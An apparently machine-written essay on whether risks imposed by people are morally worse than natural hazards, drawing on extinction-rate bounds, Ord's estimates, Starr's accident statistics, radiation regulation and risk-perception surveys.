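# The moral difference between natural hazards and risks imposed by people

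## What natural hazards and imposed risks are

A natural hazard is a source of possible harm that no one's action created, such as an asteroid or a newly emerged virus. An imposed risk is a chance of harm that one party's action creates for others who have not agreed to it. Both can threaten the same people with the same chance of death, and philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about whether the imposed risk is then morally worse. The answer affects how much a society should spend to guard against each. It matters most for human extinction, because people can now add to a danger that for most of history came only from nature.

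In a hypothetical city of a million people, each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year from a falling meteorite. In a second city of the same size, the danger is instead a factory whose owners save money by running it without a filter, and the fumes give each resident the same chance of dying this year. The expected number of deaths is one in each city, the deaths are equally quick, and the victims lose the same number of years of life. What is the moral difference between the two risks?

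### Five features that usually go together

The factory's risk differs from the meteorite's in at least five ways. Someone created it. The owners could have asked the residents for their consent and did not. They could have avoided the exposure by fitting the filter. They keep the money they save, while the residents bear the risk of death. If a resident does die, the family knows whom to sue.

These features tend to occur together, though ordinary cases can have one without another, so it is easy to attribute an objection to the wrong one. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observed that societal risks, such as those from liquefied natural gas plants, tend to be involuntary, while individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet, are more a matter of choice. But someone who objects to a gas plant may be objecting to the owners' profits, or to never having had a vote, and might have no complaint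 about a public plant that the town had approved.

Smoking is a large hazard that is entirely human in origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) puts the chance that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life at about 50%. For an adult who knows this and buys cigarettes anyway, smoking is a voluntary risk, meaning a chance of harm that a person knowingly takes on and could refuse. The smoker has consented and gets the pleasure of smoking, though refusing becomes harder with addiction. Someone at the next table who breathes the smoke faces an imposed risk from the same cigarette.

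Even when nobody made the river rise, a buyer who has studied the flood map and chooses a cheaper house on the flood plain consents to the risk about as fully as a smoker consents to the risks of smoking. The buyer could live elsewhere and gains from the lower price. A tenant who can afford nothing else faces the same flood risk but consents to it in a much weaker sense. If a landowner upstream drained a marsh that used to hold floodwater, part of the hazard is no longer natural.

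A vaccine's side effects are human-made, and the patient agrees to the risk of them. The patient can avoid that risk by refusing the vaccine, but only by accepting a larger risk from the disease. The vaccine benefits both the patient and the people around them. When the patient is an infant, a parent consents to a risk that the infant bears. The other four features don't settle whether a manufacturer that took every care must still pay for an injury, which is a question for the law.

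The factory's owners impose a risk without wanting anyone to die. The encyclopedia's entry on risk compares throwing a brick down onto a person with throwing one off a high building without checking who is below. It is not obvious that a calculation of probabilities would capture the moral difference between these acts. The entry recommends considering the act of imposing a risk as well as its size, including who contributed to the risk, with what intentions, and how the danger and benefits are distributed among people.

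### Risk, badness and wrongness

People commonly use the word "risk" for an unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking), its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. The last meaning became standard among engineers after an American study of reactor safety in 1975. If severity is measured in deaths, multiplying it by probability gives the expected number of deaths. Using "hazard" for the source of harm and "risk" for the chance of harm is less confusing.

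The expected number of deaths doesn't show how the deaths are spread. If the million residents face independent chances, there is a 37% chance that no one dies this year and a 26% chance that two or more do. If the danger is instead a single object large enough to destroy the city, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise no one does. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who goes by expected deaths alone must prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing fifty people to a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one, since the first has half as many expected deaths. A cautious person might reasonably prefer the second, to avoid the larger disaster. The same rule favours giving one person a 90% chance of death over giving a hundred people a 1% chance each, which many would think unfair to the one. So a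 fair comparison between a natural and an imposed risk has to hold fixed both the expected number of deaths and how they are spread.

Badness is how much is lost in an outcome, while wrongness is whether someone violated a duty in bringing it about. On the simplest view, a death from a meteorite and a death from fumes that someone released are equally bad, but only the second can be wrong. Someone might also hold that dying through another person's greed makes the outcome itself worse, but that claim needs its own defence. Much of the argument over imposed risk is easier to follow once it is clear whether "worse" refers to badness or wrongness.

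Judging wrongness raises the distinction between doing and allowing harm, or between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts the best-known test of whether the distinction matters, which the philosopher James Rachels devised in 1975. Smith drowns a young cousin in the bath. Jones, who came with the same plan, finds the cousin already unconscious under the water and watches without helping. Rachels thought Jones no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied in 1989 that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that the right not to be harmed is harder to override than the right to be helped. On this view, an unjustified failure to help can still be as bad as an unjustified killing, so Smith and Jones may be equally blameworthy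 even if the distinction matters.

A poisoner whose doses leave the victim a 20% chance of living has still killed if the victim dies. Likewise, the factory's owners do harm rather than allow it, even if the harm was unlikely. Inaction can also count as doing harm, as when an actor ruins a performance by not turning up. A natural hazard can involve wrongdoing too. If astronomers saw the meteorite coming and a government that could deflect it chose not to, that government would have allowed the deaths.

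Two moral theories give these distinctions very different weight. Consequentialism is the view that acts should be judged only by the value of their outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, normative properties "depend only on consequences". A consequentialist therefore gives the distinction between doing and allowing no weight in itself. Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles no one could reasonably reject. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave it this form in 1998, and the encyclopedia's entry on contractualism reproduces his formula. A contractualist asks whether a resident could reasonably reject a principle that lets factory owners save money in this way. The resident seems to have reasonable grounds to reject it, because the resident bears the danger and gets nothing in return. No comparable question arises about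 the meteorite, because it does not act on principles.

### How large the natural risk of extinction is

Extinction risk is the probability, over a stated period, that no humans survive. Part of it is natural background risk, which people face from nature whatever anyone does. Nobody can estimate that part directly, because *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, and adding up the known hazards would miss any that nobody has thought of. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead reasoned from how long humans have already survived.

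If the annual chance of natural extinction is a constant, μ, the probability that a species lasts at least *t* years is e^(−μt). Modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so *t* is roughly 200,000 for humanity. If μ were higher than about 1 in 14,500, the chance of humanity surviving this long would have been less than one in a million.

e^(−200,000μ) = 1/1,000,000

μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 13.8 / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

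That is about 1 in 14,000 a year. A higher rate would make the record even more surprising. At 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. A reader who thinks the one-in-a-million cutoff allows rates that are too high can instead rule out every rate that gives survival less than a one-in-ten chance. With either cutoff, a record twice as long halves the highest rate allowed.

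| Record of survival | Highest annual risk if survival was at least a 1-in-1,000,000 event | Highest annual risk if survival was at least a 1-in-10 event |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

These figures measure how badly a given rate fits the record, not the probability that the true rate is that high. That probability also depends on what one believed before seeing the record, though few prior beliefs would outweigh odds of a million to one.

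Only a species that lasted long enough to invent fossil dating can do this calculation, so its record of survival may have had to be long whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this objection by adding a step that humans must reach before they can study their own past. When that step arrives at random, the one-in-a-million bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2, even if the step is extremely slow on average. This is because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few lineages that developed science would mostly have done so early and would have a short history behind them. The bound fails only if science needs a nearly fixed period of about 190,000 years or more. The researchers thought this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

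Other evidence is consistent with the bound of one extinction per 14,000 years. A high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is well under the bound. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once every 6 million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur at a rate closer to the bound, about one every 17,000 years on one recent estimate. But humans survived a much larger eruption, Toba, 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

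The bound's main weakness is that it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. A virus that would once have died out in a single valley can now spread by plane. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. The bound also doesn't cover threats that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. On his estimate, if one nuclear war in a thousand ended in human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious bound on natural risk.

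### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the three people who derived the bound, also estimated the risks from human-made dangers. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave these chances of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years, which are one author's judgement.

| Source | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
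| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with human ones) | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts this definition. The 1 in 10 for AI is therefore the estimated chance of any such catastrophe, not of extinction alone.

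The figures are also based on very different kinds of evidence. Estimates of natural risk draw on craters, volcanic deposits and the survival record, and Ord's total of 1 in 10,000 is just under the tightest bound above, about 1 in 8,700 per century. The AI figure comes from expert opinion. According to Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction*, a typical AI expert gave about a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, and people working on its safety gave an 80% chance of coming through that with humanity still in control. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives the AI figure of 10%.

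Ord warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, was surprised that even this margin was so narrow, and could not tell whether the AI figure covers people misusing obedient systems as well as systems that escape control. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it is reasonable to see the estimates as partly guesswork, and note that critics consider those for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. These complaints are fair, but even if the AI estimate were a hundred times too high, it would still be ten times Ord's figure for all natural risks together and a thousand times his figure for asteroids, which some writers propose as the benchmark for an acceptable artificial risk.

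In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed his estimates but issued no new numbers, saying that none had "moved that far". He judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. He considered the developments in AI mixed, because governments had begun to take the danger seriously but a race among a few laboratories had become one among the largest companies on Earth.

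## Accident statistics and safety rules: which risks societies accept

People who judge an artificial risk against the risk from asteroids assume that the dangers people already live with show which further dangers they should accept. Engineers made the same assumption decades before anyone applied it to human extinction. In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out a society's standards for risk from its accident statistics. He thought societies settle by trial and error on a balance between what a technology is worth to them and how many people it kills. If so, past accidents would show how safe a new technology has to be.

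### Starr's comparison of risks and benefits

Starr began by dividing the deaths from an activity by the hours people spent exposed to it. If a million skiers spend 50 hours each on the slopes in a winter and 50 of them die, the risk is one death per million hours. With an hourly rate, one can compare the risk of a weekend sport with that of a power station that people live beside all year.

Starr then put a money value on the benefit to each person involved. For voluntary activities, Starr used roughly what participants spend on them. For involuntary ones, such as living in an economy that runs on electricity, Starr estimated how much the activity adds to a person's annual income. Plotting risk against benefit gave a separate curve for each type.

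*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a reanalysis for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, quotes the three results that made the article famous. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The death rate from disease appeared to be a psychological yardstick for other risks.

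About one American in a hundred died each year in the 1960s, mostly from disease. That is roughly one death per million hours lived. Deaths per hour of car travel had fallen as cars spread, and were slightly below the disease rate by the time most people travelled by car. Starr thought this probably reflected society's real judgement of how much risk car travel was worth.

Starr put natural hazards on the involuntary curve, along with electric power, commercial aviation and motor vehicles, which by then most Americans could hardly do without. So the factor of 1,000 compares chosen risks with unchosen ones, and can't show whether people mind a factory more than a flood, because both would be on the same curve. In later papers, Starr treated the death rate from natural hazards, about one in a million a year, as a floor below which people take little notice of a risk.

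### What Otway and Cohen recalculated

Otway and Cohen used Starr's data and method to check whether his curves fitted. The cube law came partly from American mines, where accident rates rose with roughly the third power of the hourly wage. But most of a miner's wage is for digging coal, whatever the danger. Otway and Cohen therefore subtracted about $2.00 an hour, their estimate of the pay for basic services in 1967, and treated only the rest as payment for risk. The relationship between accident rates and this payment was almost a straight line. For example, raising the wage from $2.50 to $4.00 multiplies its cube by about four, and it also multiplies the part above $2.00 by four, from 50 cents to $2.00.

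Even the straight line may not mean much, because large coal mines generally paid better than small ones and had fewer accidents. Connolly and Mazur added data from other kinds of mining and from several states, and concluded that the figures didn't justify inferring any relationship.

In the best fit for the voluntary activities outside mining, risk rose with the 1.8 power of the benefit. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards, so that point's position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. In the best fit to the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit.

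Curves with such different slopes can't stay a constant factor apart. With these exponents, the gap shrinks about eighteenfold each time the benefit doubles, so a thousandfold gap would vanish before the third doubling. Past the crossing, people would accept more involuntary than voluntary risk for the same benefit. Otway and Cohen concluded that any numerical factor drawn from these data "would seem speculative". They also distrusted their own curves, because moving a single point could change them greatly.

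Starr's data points depended on debatable choices. He estimated how much output might fall without electricity, and so valued it at about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of American output per head. Otway and Cohen noted that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries came to only about $100 per person. Under Starr's cube law, a tenfold cut in the benefit lowers the acceptable risk a thousandfold. At $100, electric power would therefore fall on the voluntary curve, leaving no gap for that point.

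Rising incomes offered an alternative to the disease yardstick. Car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income after inflation grew about fourfold, so people may have taken to cars mainly because they could afford them. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a good deal to whether people accept it. They also noted that Starr had properly qualified his results, though others often left out his caveats when citing them. The evidence still indicates that people accept greater risks when they are voluntary, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much greater.

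### From tolerated to acceptable

Even perfect accident statistics would show only which dangers people put up with, and people may put up with a danger because they don't know how large it is. Otway and Cohen pointed out that a table of death rates doesn't record what anyone believed about the risk at the time, which is one reason later researchers turned to questionnaires.

People may also have lived with a risk because they had no choice. Smallpox killed a large share of those it infected, and for centuries nobody could stop it. Someone applying Starr's method in 1700 would have recorded an enormous risk that society apparently accepted. Once vaccination made eradication possible, governments paid for it, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The same problem applies to natural hazards in general. Nobody agrees to the risk of lightning in exchange for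 a benefit, so the death rate from lightning can't show what risk people would accept from a company in exchange for cheap power.

Starr also applied the method to the Vietnam War. Starr assumed that Americans expected some long-range benefit from the war, and found that its risk to society as a whole was not much different from the risk from disease. In 1969, the year the article appeared, hundreds of thousands of Americans marched against the war. The risk was also averaged over the whole population, although most of the Americans who died were young men, many of them conscripts.

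The method can also pass on old mistakes. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a criterion for judging nuclear ones. If governments had been too lax with conventional stations, applying this criterion would make them just as lax with nuclear ones.

Accident records can reveal inconsistency. A government that spends a fortune to prevent one death from a reactor, but won't pay for a crash barrier that would prevent ten, should have to explain why. Perhaps the reactor's neighbours have a stronger claim because someone is imposing the risk on them, or perhaps the government is wasting money. Which explanation is right is the moral question, and it can't be answered from accident records.

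### Radon and reactors

Radiation regulators have given reasons for using nature as a standard, so there is more to assess in their rules than in a death rate. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations many governments follow, advised in 1990 that a member of the public should get no more than 100 millirem a year from regulated sources. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for the harm done to different organs. One of the ICRP's reasons was that natural sources other than radon already give people about 100 millirem a year, and at least twice that in some places. The ICRP argued that people might not welcome this variation but could hardly call it unacceptable.

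Few people would turn down a job in Denver because cosmic rays are stronger there. This is decent evidence that an extra 100 millirem of radiation is a small harm, but weaker evidence that a company is entitled to impose that dose on people. Similarly, a shopkeeper who secretly overcharges a customer has cheated them, even if the overcharge is smaller than the usual price differences between shops.

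In 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, adopted rules that followed the International Commission on Radiological Protection's advice on public exposure to radiation. The limit in those rules excludes natural background radiation, most of which comes from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses.

| Exposure in the United States | Dose per year | Legal status |
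|---|---|---|
| Average natural background | About 310 millirem, roughly two-thirds of it from radon | No limit |
| Home at the government's radon action level | Several hundred millirem, depending on the conversion used | Advice to the owner |
| Member of the public, from an NRC-licensed facility | 100 millirem | Legal limit |
| Radiation worker | 5,000 millirem | Legal limit |

A nuclear plant that gave its neighbours half the average radon dose would break the law. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises homeowners to act when radon reaches 4 picocuries per litre of air, but does not require them to. The agency estimates that a lifetime at that level could give lung cancer to about 7 in every 1,000 people who have never smoked.

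The ICRP explains this difference by how easily someone can control the source, although the difference looks like a strong official preference for natural over imposed risk. An operator can design a plant to meet a limit before it opens, whereas a family usually finds the radon already in the house and has to pay to remove it. The family also decides whether the lower risk is worth the money. Fining it for a high reading would punish the people in danger. Tenants are in a position closer to that of the plant's neighbours, because a landlord can save money by leaving the radon in place.

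The NRC's annual radiation dose limit for workers is fifty times its limit for the public. The NRC chose the worker limit in 1991 so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. The ICRP recommends a stricter limit for workers, an average of 2,000 millirem a year, which is twenty times the public limit. Workers are paid and can leave, so a higher limit for them fits the idea that consent matters. But both ratios are far below the factor of 1,000 that Starr estimated between the voluntary and involuntary risks people accept.

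### A thousandth of other risks

In 1986 the NRC set a different kind of standard for reactor accidents. For a person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans generally face. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC's *Commission Policy Statements* still list this policy. An NRC history of the goals includes an early proposal from the Electric Power Research Institute, which Starr had gone on to lead.

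The NRC chose the figure so that living near a plant would add no significant risk and the neighbours would have no special cause for concern. It put an American's chance of dying in an accident at about 1 in 2,000 a year, which makes the ceiling for prompt deaths 1 in 2 million. The risk from the factory without a filter, at one in a million, would be twice that ceiling.

Most of the risks in this yardstick are not natural. Car crashes count towards the accident total, and smoking causes many of the cancers. Taken literally, the goal would let reactors become more dangerous if more Americans died of drug overdoses, most of which are officially classed as accidents. A rise in overdose deaths seems a poor reason to give a plant's neighbours less protection.

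A small percentage can also mean many people. The NRC cites a figure that about 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers. Among 50,000 people living near a plant, that is 10,000 deaths. If the plant increased that number by a thousandth, it would cause ten more. The total would typically vary by about ninety through chance alone, so nobody could detect the ten extra deaths in the statistics or identify the families with a claim against the operator. That makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, but the deaths would be no less serious.

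### Doses below the limit

For about fifty years American operators have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even below the limit. A plant that could cheaply cut its neighbours' dose from 20 millirem to 10 had to do so, although they were getting about 300 from nature. This duty probably exists because the operator could avoid the exposure and the neighbours had not agreed to it. Comparison with natural background can't explain why operators had to reduce doses that were already so much smaller.

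In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to abolish ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", but to keep the main dose limits. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the NRC expected to finish its new rules within months and that the Energy Department had already stopped using the principle. According to the American Institute of Physics, the draft keeps the scientific model behind ALARA, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose and that no dose is entirely safe.

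The NRC mainly objects to how the duty works in practice. It says that operators can't tell when they have done enough, that inspectors may enforce the rule unevenly, and that companies often spend far more to avoid a dose than the agency thinks this is worth. The agency adds that the effects of very low doses are uncertain, and that competition in energy-hungry technologies such as AI makes reform urgent. In 2021 it rejected petitions to drop ALARA, replying that the rule required only reasonable measures. It now says that this is still true but that the problems in practice need correcting.

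The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that workers and the public would get higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". The NRC estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was removing ambiguity and leaving exposure standards unchanged.

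Operators can already apply for permission to exceed the public limit of 100 millirem, up to 500. A neighbour exposed to 500 millirem would get more radiation from the facility than the average American gets from nature. The NRC's proposed rule would allow variances case by case, with what the NRC calls adequate controls. The campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap objected in *FINAL CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) that this would remove the 500-millirem cap.

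## Surveys: how people rank and value natural and man-made risks

In the 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon began asking people directly what they thought of different risks. Their questionnaires offered another way to test Starr's idea that people accept far greater risks, perhaps a thousand times greater, when the risks are voluntary.

### The questionnaire of 1978

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues gave a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power, to 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their families. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Other participants judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then said how much riskier each item could be and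 still be acceptable, or how much safer it would have to be to become acceptable.

The participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. One scale asked whether people take on the risk voluntarily, and another whether they can avoid harm through skill or care. The rest covered how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, how much people dread it and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

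Answers on these scales overlapped a good deal. For example, participants usually thought that voluntary risks were also familiar and controllable. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, which replaces overlapping scales with a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the differences between items. They needed only two scores, which psychologists now usually call "unknown risk" and "dread risk". Unknown risk is high for new and poorly understood dangers with delayed effects, and dread risk is high for dangers that seem deadly, catastrophic and frightening.

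Voluntariness had almost nothing to do with how risky people thought something was. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, report a correlation of 0.08 between voluntariness and perceived risk in the 1978 data, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between items. The correlation for dread was 0.64, which accounts for about 41%. *Rating the Risks*, an article by Slovic's group, describes similar results from students and League members. The researchers could predict both groups' risk judgments almost perfectly from ratings of dread and deadliness and the participants' own guesses about deaths in a normal and a disastrous year, which left very little for voluntariness to explain.

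Nuclear power illustrates why voluntariness can look more important than it is. Participants rated it as involuntary, but also as unfamiliar, uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreaded. Almost 40% expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, while an official study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. People who expect so many deaths have a reason to fear reactors whether or not anyone asked for their consent. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of a paper by Slovic, Fischhoff and a colleague, likewise lists the potential for catastrophe, "not involuntariness", among the most important characteristics of a risk.

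People may still object to having risks imposed on them, because the participants were judging how likely something was to kill, not whether anyone had a right to expose them to it. A neighbour of the factory without a filter could rate its danger as tiny and still be furious with the owners. The voluntariness scale also gave each item a single score, although the same item can be voluntary for one person and imposed on another. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study, participants placed handguns towards the voluntary end, at 2.76 out of 7, which fits people who own handguns better than people who are shot with them.

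None of the 30 items was a natural hazard, so the studies can compare nuclear power with skiing but not with an earthquake.

### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same 30 items to Americans recruited through an online labour market in August 2013, and kept the answers of 75 of them. The risk ranking had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.83 with the 1978 ranking. For benefits, the correlation was 0.91. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were still near the top for risk, and the nine scales still reduced to two factors, unknown risk and dread risk.

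People had become more relaxed about the risks, though. In 1978, participants judged that an item should be safer half the time, but by 2013 they did so only about a quarter of the time. Some of the items had become less dangerous, and the original researchers had described the earlier participants as an environmentally minded group.

The loadings for voluntariness and control, which are the correlations between each scale and each underlying score, had also changed. The table gives them. The voluntariness scale runs from voluntary to involuntary, and the control scale from uncontrollable to controllable.

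| Scale | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |

In 1978, involuntary risks were mainly the new and mysterious ones. By 2013, they were also the dreaded ones, and lack of control had become one of the strongest components of dread. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales to predict perceived risk, each one-point step towards "involuntary" added about 10 points to perceived risk, for which the items' averages ranged from 17 to 77. Dread no longer had a significant effect once the other scales were included.

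This is some evidence that voluntariness matters more than the 1978 correlation suggested, but it is fragile because the calculation estimated nine separate effects from 30 items, and several of the scales rose and fell together. It also produced the odd result that activities seem riskier the more controllable they are, by about 15 points per step, even though people dread the uncontrollable ones. Fox-Glassman and Weber cautioned that both studies were too small to compare numerically.

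The repeat also found that perceived benefits rose by about 16 points for each step towards involuntary risk. Electric power had the highest benefit score, and participants rated only nuclear power and pesticides as more involuntary. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that a society is more likely to impose a risk on its members when the technology is very useful. If so, people who tolerate power stations may still object to having the risk imposed on them but think the electricity is worth it, so their tolerance doesn't show that they are indifferent to consent.

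### Deaths from terrorism, disasters and traffic

The economist W. Kip Viscusi compared natural and human causes of death in a survey that asked people to choose between lives rather than rate dangers. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, a nationally representative sample of Americans valued preventing terrorism deaths almost twice as highly as preventing natural disaster deaths, and about the same as preventing traffic deaths.

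Respondents never had to weigh terrorism against disasters directly. In one series of questions they chose between policies that would prevent different numbers of traffic deaths and disaster deaths, and in another between traffic deaths and terrorism deaths. Traffic was the common reference, much as two currencies can be compared through the dollar. Viscusi then estimated a weight for each kind of death. A policy's value, *V*, is the number of deaths it prevents multiplied by the weight for that kind of death, and the chance that a respondent picks policy A over policy B is

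1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Respondents should split evenly between two policies if they value them equally. For example, if terrorism deaths had exactly twice the weight of disaster deaths, a policy that prevents 100 terrorism deaths would be as attractive as one that prevents 200 disaster deaths. The estimated weights are the ones that best fit people's choices. Having lived through a hurricane raised the weight on disaster deaths by more than a third.

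The result fits a simple division between human and natural causes only at first sight. Deaths from terrorism and traffic, both caused by people, counted for more than deaths from disasters. But terrorism did not come out well ahead of traffic, as it should have if people were mainly objecting to what one person does to another. Terrorists kill strangers on purpose, while most fatal crashes are accidents, and many of the dead were driving, some of them drunk.

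Self-interest may have raised the traffic figure. Americans were far more likely to die on the road than in an attack, so respondents who chose the traffic policy were partly protecting themselves. The terrorism figure could then have been as high because people dread terrorism and can do little to avoid it. Viscusi mentioned both dread and involuntariness as reasons for its high value. On this reading, the two weights match by coincidence. Self-interest can't fully explain the terrorism figure, though, since even people at little risk from terrorism valued preventing terrorism deaths much more highly than preventing disaster deaths.

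The low value for disasters also has an explanation largely unrelated to their being natural. Viscusi thought that some respondents saw disaster victims as having put themselves in danger, for instance by living on an exposed coast and expecting insurance or the government to pay for the damage. *National survey evidence on disasters and relief* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2006) reports further answers from what appears to be the same survey, of 1,077 adults in April 2006. Four-fifths favoured government relief for disaster victims, but only a third did when the victims lived in high-risk areas. Hurricane Katrina had killed over 1,000 people less than a year earlier, so the respondents would have remembered the harm disasters do.

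So the respondents may have given less weight to deaths they regarded as partly voluntary, such as that of someone who knowingly buys a cheap house on a flood plain. That would be a judgment about consent, not about natural causes. It would not apply to an asteroid large enough to end human life, because nobody could avoid it by living somewhere else.

### How large is the premium?

Governments often use the value per statistical life to compare the costs and benefits of a safety rule, so they have a practical reason to quantify any extra weight on dreaded or involuntary deaths. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* explains that this value is what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, divided by the size of the reduction. If people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the value is $7 million. Giving imposed risks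 twice the weight would justify spending $14 million to prevent one expected death from a factory's fumes.

Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Dread risks*, tried to measure such premiums with 157 people in Newcastle, Norwich and Edinburgh. Each participant chose which of two risks of death to increase, and the researchers raised the chosen increase until the participant switched to the other risk. Participants first knew only the size of the existing risks, and later answered with the causes named. Suppose someone has no preference about which of two unnamed risks rises by 10 in 50 million, but once the causes are named would accept a rise of 20 in 50 million in one to avoid a rise of 10 in 50 million in the other. The avoided cause then has a dread effect of two relative to the accepted one.

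Murder was the most dreaded cause. The table shows most of the others, relative to being killed as a pedestrian.

| Cause of death | Dread effect |
|---|---|
| Rail accident | 8.65 |
| Fire in a public place | 5.80 |
| Drowning | 1.88 |
| Accident at a hazardous production plant | 1.53 |
| Fire at home | 1.45 |
| Pedestrian accident | 1.00 |
| Other accident in the home | 0.81 |

The hazardous plant is the closest match to the factory without a filter. Its premium over a pedestrian accident was 53%, compared with 88% for drowning, which usually isn't anyone's fault. Drivers also impose a risk on pedestrians, yet pedestrian accidents were near the bottom. Because Chilton and colleagues used "dread" to cover everything from pain to blame and lack of control, the figures can't isolate the effect of imposition, but they show little sign of a strong one.

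The figures also depend heavily on how one averages the responses, so a government using them to decide how much more to spend on railway safety could get very different answers. The median ratio for rail accidents against pedestrian accidents was 3.1. The geometric mean, which the researchers preferred and which the table uses, was about 8.6. The ordinary average was 14,532, and it fell to 185 when the researchers removed the four highest and four lowest responses.

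Many participants also handled small probabilities strangely. Given existing risks of 400 and 10 in 50 million, someone who only wants to survive should find an extra 10 in 50 million almost equally bad whichever risk it is added to. But 112 of the 157 participants tended to even out the totals. In the extreme case, a person would accept an increase of up to 400 in the smaller risk to avoid an increase of 10 in the larger one. Chilton and colleagues argue that the effect of this habit cancels out if people apply it both before and after they learn the causes. That is reasonable, but it requires people to be consistent in an unfamiliar and difficult task.

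People may not place a higher value per statistical life on preventing deaths from a cause they dread. Participants tended to care more about causes that were already likely to kill them, and rail accidents and public fires are rare. Earlier research that Chilton and colleagues cite found that people valued preventing deaths from these two causes slightly less than preventing road deaths.

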